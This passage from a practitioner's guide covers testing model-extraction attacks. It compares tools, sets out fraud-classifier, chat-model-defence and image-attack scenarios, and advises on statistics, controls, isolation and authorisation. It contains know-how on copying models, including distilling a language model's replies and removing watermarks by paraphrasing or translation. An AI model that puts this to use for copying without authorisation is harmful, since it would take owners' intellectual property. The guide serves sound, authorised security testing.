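When the service is busy, the code waits for the time given in the reply, provided it is in seconds. Other errors, including an unknown class name, stop the run. Stopping is safer than saving a blank answer, which can distort the results. MEA-Bench, for example, gives a similarity score of 0 if only one of the two models returns an empty response, and 1 if both do. If network failures left 30 of the victim's 3,000 responses blank, a similarity of 0.34 would fall by about 0.003, which is more than the gap between SODA and SeqKD.

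The code saves each answer under a fingerprint of the photograph, so a restarted test continues where it stopped. Changing the preprocessing changes the fingerprint, which prevents the code from reusing an answer to a different input. Testers should also record the date and the victim's version, because an update during the test would mix answers from two models. MEA-Bench's run records include the model version, settings, software packages and checksums of the output files. Anyone with the stored inputs and answers can train a surrogate, so they need as much protection as the victim model.

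To cap the cost, the code counts each request before sending it, including retries, and keeps the count after a restart. For 6,000 photographs, a cap of 6,300 requests leaves some room for retries. At $2 per 1,000 requests, the test would cost at most $12.60. A spending limit on the account is a useful backup, because a second script with its own database would start a new count.

Language-model services usually charge by the token, so a cap on requests does not by itself control spending. At MEA-Bench's maximum response length of 1,536 tokens, 1,000 responses could contain 1.5 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost about $15, plus the cost of the prompts. The 3,000 evaluation responses could cost another $46.

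### Gaps in coverage

None of the tools in the tables lists an extraction attack on object detectors, speech recognisers or image generators. ART added support for YOLO object detectors in version 1.20.0, according to NewReleases, but all three of its extraction attacks require a classifier. Graph models have somewhat broader coverage, since *GraphIP-Bench* includes smaller experiments on predicting missing edges and classifying whole graphs.

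Few tools support victims that return more than a single label but less than a full set of scores. Many services return only the top few classes, and some add an explanation or, for text, the probabilities of individual tokens. No tool in the tables lists an attack designed for explanations, and MEA-Bench excludes token probabilities by design. An owner whose service returns either would need to write new code.

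Parameter recovery is another gap, especially for graph models. *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to recover a graph network's parameters from labels alone. Methods for ordinary networks don't carry over directly, partly because the attacker can't see how the model combines each node with its neighbours. PyGIP lists no attack of this kind, so its results are little evidence of whether someone could recover the exact weights.

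Combined tests of attacks and defences are rare. *GraphIP-Bench* is the only one of these tools that reports running all its attacks against all its defences, a total of 144 pairs for each graph. MEA-Bench's six attacks and ten defences could form 60 pairs, but its published results cover 27, and none of those 27 pairs includes LoRD, GAD or Model Leeching. The gap is slightly smaller than the number of missing pairs suggests, because LoRD, GAD and SODA send the same prompts as SeqKD, so a query detector would give the same result for all four. Amulet has only one extraction attack to pair with its defences.

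Oliynyk and colleagues find that the field has no unified way to report performance and that many papers leave out relevant measures. None of the tools in the tables reports transferability as a standard result for extraction, although ART has the evasion attacks needed to measure it. Reports of fidelity for each class are also uncommon. If a fraud model flags 100 of 10,000 payments and a surrogate flags none, overall fidelity is 99%, but fidelity on the flagged payments is zero. Dreadnode, whose toolkit is not in the tables, shows fidelity by class and by query budget in its example report on a fraud classifier.

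### Upkeep

In the quarter to June 2026, ART 1.20.1 accounted for 63% of the library's downloads, according to pepy.tech, and older versions made up the rest. Two people who report results "from ART" may therefore have run different code, so a reported result should include the version number.

PyGIP, MEA-Bench and the original Knockoff Nets code need separate software environments. PyGIP requires Python 3.9 to 3.12, and its GPU installation command points to packages built for PyTorch 2.3. Liu and colleagues ran MEA-Bench on Python 3.10 with PyTorch 2.11, while the Knockoff Nets code specifies much older versions of both. A tester comparing all three should save predictions in a plain format, such as CSV, that one evaluation script can read.

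## How to choose a tool and check its results

A tester can narrow the choice of tools by considering fixed conditions, such as the type of victim, before those that time or money can change. The following order works for most tests.

1. Is the test allowed? No tool is suitable until the model's owner, and any company that hosts the model, has agreed. The tool's licence matters too, since ML-Doctor and PyGIP allow only non-commercial use.
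2. What kind of model is the victim? A graph network leaves PyGIP, and a chat model leaves MEA-Bench. The other tools expect a classifier.
3. What does the victim return? Labels alone rule out equation solving, ART's weight-recovery attack and data-free attacks that estimate slopes from the victim's scores. If the service does return scores, PrivacyRaven is the wrong choice because it discards them.
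4. What should the copy be able to do? Only parameter-recovery code aims at the exact function. An attacker who wants to make adversarial examples usually needs a surrogate with gradients, which rules out decision trees. Some attackers want only part of the model. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which surrogates that copied only some of the victim's classes scored higher, for the same query budget, than surrogates that copied all of them. A test of overall fidelity would miss that threat.
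5. What inputs does the attacker have? Copycat, Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief need a query pool. Without real inputs, the attacker has to generate them.
6. How many queries can the attacker send? A limit of 10,000 rules out the data-free attacks that need millions. It still allows a pool of pictures from a ready-made image generator, which ART can use like any other pool.
7. Does the test include a defence? Amulet, *GraphIP-Bench* and MEA-Bench come with defences and ways to measure them. With most other tools, the tester has to add the defence to the victim and run the attack twice.
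8. Does the code still run? Upkeep comes last because a well-maintained library is no use without the right attack. It can decide between two tools that both fit, such as ART and PrivacyRaven for a label-only test.

If no tool fits, the tester can raise the budget or repair old code. Changing the victim type or how detailed its answers are would test a different risk.

### A fraud classifier that returns labels

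Suppose a bank's model takes 20 numbers describing a payment and returns only "fraud" or "legitimate". CopycatCNN, part of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), is a good fit because it needs only labels. ART's `BlackBoxClassifier` accepts any prediction function, so the inputs don't have to be images. PrivacyRaven also assumes an attacker who sees only labels, but it is unmaintained and its published example uses image-shaped inputs.

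The main shortcoming of CopycatCNN here is that it draws its queries at random. If the victim flags 1% of payments, 5,000 queries will find only about 50 flagged ones. The surrogate may learn to flag nothing and still reach 99% fidelity, so the tester should measure fidelity for each class:

```python
v = victim.predict(test).argmax(axis=1)      # 1 = fraud
s = stolen.predict(test).argmax(axis=1)
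caught = np.mean(s[v == 1] == 1)             # share of the victim's flags copied
false_flags = np.mean(s[v == 0] == 1)        # flags the victim didn't raise
```

If `caught` is 0.6 and the test set has 100 flagged payments, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the tester needs many more flagged payments to distinguish two similar attacks. The tester can also add payments that resemble known fraud to the query pool. That makes the attack stronger, but the report has to state that the attacker had such data.

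Dreadnode's *Extraction* guide describes a `copycat` attack for victim models that return labels. Unlike ART, the toolkit reports fidelity for each class. However, Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming* page lists a platform login as a prerequisite, so a bank should find out what data leaves its network. Setting `export_model=True` in the attack registers the copied model in Dreadnode's hub, where it stays private until the user publishes it.

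According to Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML Targets on Cloud*, the attacks need only a web endpoint that returns a label or probabilities. The command-line version in the extraction guide also needs the endpoint to supply a pool of inputs and lists of member and non-member records, which a real fraud service wouldn't do. Dreadnode treats fidelity above about 0.9 as a sign of a functional clone, but the surrogate that flags nothing would pass that test.

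Published results for other tabular models may not apply to this victim. The attacker in *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of extraction guided by explanations, benefits from a victim that returns a probability for every class as well as a label, and from a surrogate in the same model family as the victim.

### A defence for a language model

A company may want to know whether altering its chat model's replies makes the model harder to copy. MEA-Bench is the most suitable tool for this because it can train surrogates on the original and altered replies to the same prompts, with the same training settings. Its main shortcoming is that it doesn't provide a score for the surrogate before extraction, so the company has to measure that itself.

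In their defence experiments, for example, Liu and colleagues measured similarity scores without a defence of −0.019 for SeqKD, 0.043 for SODA and 0.142 for QEDKS, on a scale where 0 is typical of unrelated texts. SeqKD and SODA left little similarity for a defence to remove, so QEDKS is a better first test of whether a defence reduces similarity in this setup. Starting with an instruction-tuned surrogate might also help, though its score would start higher, leaving less room for extraction to raise it.

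Some of the reported effects are small enough to be noise. Trace Rewriting, one of the methods that alter replies, lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points against the three attacks. The choice of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about half a point, although testing both surrogates on the same questions cancels part of this error when they are compared. The experiments also used only one extraction seed, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

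The company should assume that an attacker will try to undo the defence. MEA-Bench can rewrite replies before training, either by paraphrasing them or by translating them into French and back. Liu and colleagues sensibly hold that rewriting can count as removing a watermark only if training on the protected replies first produced a detectable one.

Liu and colleagues' own result for the Radioactivity watermark does not meet that condition. The detector's p-value was 0.309 for a surrogate trained on protected replies, and rewriting raised it to 0.528 or 0.797. A p-value of 0.309 is not evidence of a watermark, so the increases do not support their conclusion that both methods weakened it. The results show more clearly that translation made the surrogate worse, lowering its accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6% and its similarity from 0.377 to 0.088.

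A reasonable first test would use three attacks, three kinds of reply (original, protected, and protected then rewritten) and three seeds, which makes 27 training runs. The company also needs its own measure of how much the defence harms the replies customers receive.

### A new image attack

Suppose a researcher needs to compare a new rule for choosing photographs with earlier attacks. The victim returns labels, the attacker doesn't know its architecture, and the pool contains unrelated photographs. The original Knockoff Nets code is a suitable starting point because it separates querying from training. The researcher can replace the querying script and train every surrogate with the same training script, so differences in training won't affect the comparison.

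Its main shortcomings are that it provides only one family of attacks, from 2019, and needs old software. The researcher should add a newer attack for comparison, such as *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which uses an ensemble of surrogates to choose queries and has public code. Rerunning both attacks on the new victim is safer than copying scores from the papers.

The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues shows that few published attacks can be compared directly. They argue that two attacks are comparable only if they share the same one of the 24 combinations of data, answers and architecture knowledge from the first section. The combination in this example has the most papers, at most 11 of the 47, and it is unclear in two of them whether the architectures differed. A quarter of the combinations have no papers, and more than half have at most three.

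Even within one combination, papers often leave out details needed to compare attacks. Only 7 of the 47 papers state whether the victim started from pretrained weights, and 18 state this for the surrogate. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues list four earlier attacks that sent 30,000 unrelated images to a CIFAR-10 classifier and received labels. Fidelity was reported for three of them, at 78.4%, 82.1% and 84.1%, and only accuracy for the fourth. For two of the four, the victim's accuracy was not reported. A reader can't tell how much of the 5.7-point spread in fidelity comes from the attacks.

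#### Recommendations from the review

The review recommends that, before an experiment starts, researchers write down what the attacker has: the data, the type of answers the victim returns, any knowledge of the architecture, any pretrained models and the query budget. Image generators count as pretrained models because they contain information from their own training data. Researchers should also check for overlap between the query pool and the victim's data. To compare a new attack with an old result, they can reuse the old victim or train a new one to about the same accuracy.

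These conditions also have to match the experiment. Few of the 47 papers state them explicitly, and some that do then report experiments that don't match them.

Researchers should report accuracy and fidelity, along with the victim's accuracy. They should not use part of a standard test set for queries, because scores on the rest are hard to compare with other results. The review also recommends relating the number of queries to the size of the victim or its training set. For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 45,000 queries amount to 0.9 per training image. Researchers should also remove each new component in turn to see whether it helps.

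The review recommends that researchers then try the attack against defences and real services, publish failures, and release code with instructions. Real services are hard to test because they can change without notice, and their owners may not reveal enough information to calculate accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues also warn that copying a commercial model for research can harm its owner's intellectual property. A researcher therefore needs the operator's agreement or, better, a separate copy of the service that won't change during the test.

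The review distinguishes the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs. The budget is an external limit set by money or by the service. If an attack with a budget of 50,000 queries stops improving after 8,000, both numbers belong in the report.

The number of queries an attacker can realistically make varies widely. In a survey the review cites, outsiders most often couldn't query a deployed model at all, and the second most common case was that they could query it without limit. Some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries.

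### Which choices change the result

For *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked each with 180 setups, varying the surrogate, the data, the number of queries and the way of choosing them. All three victims returned labels only. The following results are for a single victim, a pretrained ResNet-34 with 97.1% accuracy:

| Surrogate | Query images | Queries | Fidelity |
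|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | Generated | 1,000 | 23.6% |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | Generated | 45,000 | 51.0% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | Generated | 1,000 | 67.1% |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 48.2% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 82.7% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 96.8% |

With 1,000 generated images, changing the surrogate added 43.5 points, while sending 45 times as many queries with the weaker surrogate added only 27.4. The two surrogates differ in both architecture and starting weights, and none of the experiments used a ResNet surrogate trained from scratch, so the results can't show how much of the 43.5-point gain came from pretraining.

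#### The victim's accuracy

A more accurate victim was usually easier to copy. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and a pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate, fidelity was 96.8% for the victim above and 93.5% for another ResNet-34 victim with 93.6% accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute this to the victim's mistakes, which are hard to copy and which a more accurate victim makes less often.

Fidelity tends to rise with the victim's accuracy, although they describe that accuracy as a limit. Their ResNet-34 surrogate slightly exceeded it, reaching 91.95% fidelity to a SimpleNet victim with 91.76% accuracy. The tendency can also reverse: with 45,000 generated images, the SimpleNet surrogate reached 68.3% fidelity to the less accurate ResNet-34 victim and only 51.0% to the more accurate one. The less accurate victim had also been trained from scratch, and they suggest that matching the victim's training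 method helps the attacker.

#### Choosing the queries

The team tested active learning, the approach behind ActiveThief, on generated images with a ResNet-18 surrogate. With 10,000 queries, it raised fidelity by 3.3 to 5.2 points, depending on the victim. With 1,000, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point loss to a 1.9-point gain. They conclude that an early surrogate has been trained on too little data to select useful queries.

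Active learning's gain of 4.5 points over random selection at 20,000 queries may be partly due to chance. With random selection, fidelity to the pretrained victim fell from 72.1% at 5,000 queries to 69.2% at 20,000. More images of the same kind should not normally make the copy worse, so the scores probably vary by a few points between runs, and the random run at 20,000 may have been unusually poor.

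#### The test images

Attackers who score a surrogate on leftover query images can badly misjudge its fidelity. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on 45,000 generated images had 92.9% fidelity on other generated images but 77.3% on the CIFAR-10 test set. When the query images were photographs from CINIC-10, a related but harder collection, fidelity was lower on the leftover photographs (77.9%) than on the CIFAR-10 test set (89.6%). An owner should score the surrogate on the inputs the victim normally receives.

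All these figures come from one image task, so the size of each effect may be different elsewhere.

### Checks before trusting a score

The first check is to reproduce one published setting, preferably the one closest to the planned test, because code that runs can still fall short of published results. MET's versions of two attacks scored about four and ten points below the original results, and the choice of test images can't explain gaps that large.

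The next step is to run random querying as a baseline, with the same pool, surrogate and number of queries. Without it, a tester can credit the query selection rule with a result that comes mainly from a good pool. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* found that the pool matters more than the rule.

The new attack and the random baseline must have the same total number of queries. If the new attack trains on 10,000 answers and uses another 2,000 to decide when to stop, the baseline should also get 12,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues single out Jindal and colleagues for including validation queries in their total. Retries, discarded images, gradient estimates and follow-up questions also count toward the total. Queries that only measure the finished surrogate belong in a separate total, because an attacker could skip them.

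Some attacks also use data that they never send to the victim. In one condition of *Cutpurse*, the attack builds a grid from a whole auxiliary data set but queries the victim only on a few starting records and the inputs it generates, so the query count doesn't reflect the advantage of the extra data. In a separate analysis, the attack builds the grid from the starting records alone, which shows how much the extra data contributes.

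Repeating the test with several random seeds shows whether a difference is larger than the usual variation between runs. Suppose the new attack scores 75%, 78% and 81% in three runs, and random querying scores 74%, 77% and 80%. The averages differ by one point, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so there is no good evidence that the new attack is better. Each seed should change the choice of queries as well as the training. If the conclusion is about an architecture or a defence, the tester should also train the victim more than once.

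Finally, the surrogate should vary in architecture and pretraining. It is enough to start with a small and a large network, each trained once from scratch and once from pretrained weights. This separates the effects of architecture and pretraining, which the ResNet and SimpleNet comparison mixed together. If the attack's advantage appears with only one of these four surrogates, the claim should be limited to that surrogate.

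### A surrogate that starts at 60%

Suppose an attack begins with a pretrained language model that answers 60% of a 1,000-question test correctly. After extraction it answers 63%, and the victim answers 75%. A report that gives only the last two numbers can state that the copy retained 84% of the victim's accuracy (63 ÷ 75). But the surrogate already had 80% of it (60 ÷ 75) before the first query. The attack closed only a fifth of the gap:

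$$\frac{63-60}{75-60}=20\%.$$

The next step is to check that the gain isn't due to chance. If 90 answers changed from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong, the net gain is 30 answers, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{90+60}\approx12$. On a 1,000-question test, that is a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement on this kind of question. On a 200-question test with the same proportions, the gain would be 6 answers with a standard error of 5.5, and chance could easily explain it.

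Even a real gain in the surrogate's score may not come from the victim, because training on answers from any source can teach the surrogate the test's format. To check this, the tester can train the same starting model on the same prompts with answers from another freely available model. If the surrogate rose from 60% to 63% and this control reaches 62%, only one of the three percentage points depends on the victim's answers.

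A defence can also be judged against these numbers. One that completely blocked learning from the victim, and did no other damage, would lower the score from 63% to about 60%. In a table of final scores, a reader could mistake that three-point drop for a weak defence. If the defended surrogate scored 61.5%, the defence would have removed half of the gain from using the victim, although this test would be too small to establish that.

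Starting accuracy is a poor baseline for an image network pretrained on ImageNet. The network usually gets a new, untrained output layer for the victim's classes, so its starting accuracy is close to guessing even though its other layers already detect useful shapes. The tester can get a better baseline by training the network on a small public set of labelled images, without querying the victim, and measuring its accuracy then.

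### A failed attack does not show that a model is safe

One good copy proves that a model can be copied, but a bad copy shows only that the attack failed with the data, surrogate and number of queries used. In the experiments above, a tester who tried only SimpleNet and 1,000 generated images would have measured 23.6% fidelity and might have called the victim safe, even though another setup reached 96.8% on the same model.

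Low fidelity after a large query budget doesn't prove that a model resists extraction, although Dreadnode tells owners that their model "held" in this case. A larger budget can't make up for a poor surrogate or an unsuitable query pool, and a real attacker may have better data, several accounts or a newer method.

Tests of defences need the same caution. An attack may fail against a defended victim because it relies on unaltered answers, and a small change to the attack might make it work again. Testing only the original attack would then overestimate how well the defence works.

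When an attack fails, the tester can run a positive control by using the same code against a model that should be easy to copy, such as an undefended model trained on similar data. If the attack fails there too, the problem is probably in the code or settings. If it succeeds, the original failure is better evidence that the first model resists that particular attack.

The conclusion should state the test conditions. For the fraud model, it might read, "With 5,000 label queries and four surrogates, the best copy reproduced 60% of the victim's fraud flags." The model's owner can then compare this result with later tests and see which conditions are still untested.

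### Installing and running the test safely

Extraction tools often combine old packages with model files from strangers. A Python virtual environment keeps packages apart, but it doesn't stop malicious code from reading the user's files. A container with few permissions is safer, and a virtual machine provides more isolation. Either one should contain no production passwords and have network access only to the services the test needs. Isolation also matters for current libraries, since ART's Kubeflow component had serious flaws with no fixed release by mid-2026.

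Installing a tool usually requires internet access, but running the attack may not. The tester can download packages and data first, record their versions and checksums, and then disconnect the machine or allow it to reach only the victim. A matching checksum confirms that a file is the same as the published one, but the published file could still be harmful.

Trail of Bits maintains Fickling, a tool that decompiles and analyses pickle files to find hidden code. A scan can miss hidden code, so the file should still stay in the isolated environment. A format that stores only numbers and text is safer for sharing new results.

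Using the test data requires its own permission. Real payment records can identify customers, and sending them to an outside service may break privacy rules even if the bank owns the model. Artificial records reduce this risk but may make the results less realistic. Public image and text datasets also have licences, some of which restrict commercial use.

Before the first query, the tester and operator should agree in writing on the model version, accounts, dates, request limit and data. They should also agree on who may keep the surrogate and when to delete it. If another company hosts the model, that company's terms may forbid automated querying or training another model on the answers, and a tool's open-source licence doesn't override those terms.

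A successful test creates a working copy of the victim, so the surrogate needs protection. Oliynyk and colleagues note that current law protects machine-learning models as trade secrets and an owner can lose this protection if the model leaks. The stored answers need the same protection as the surrogate. If the test shows that someone else's model is easy to copy, the tester should tell its operator privately and give them time to fix the problem before publishing the details.
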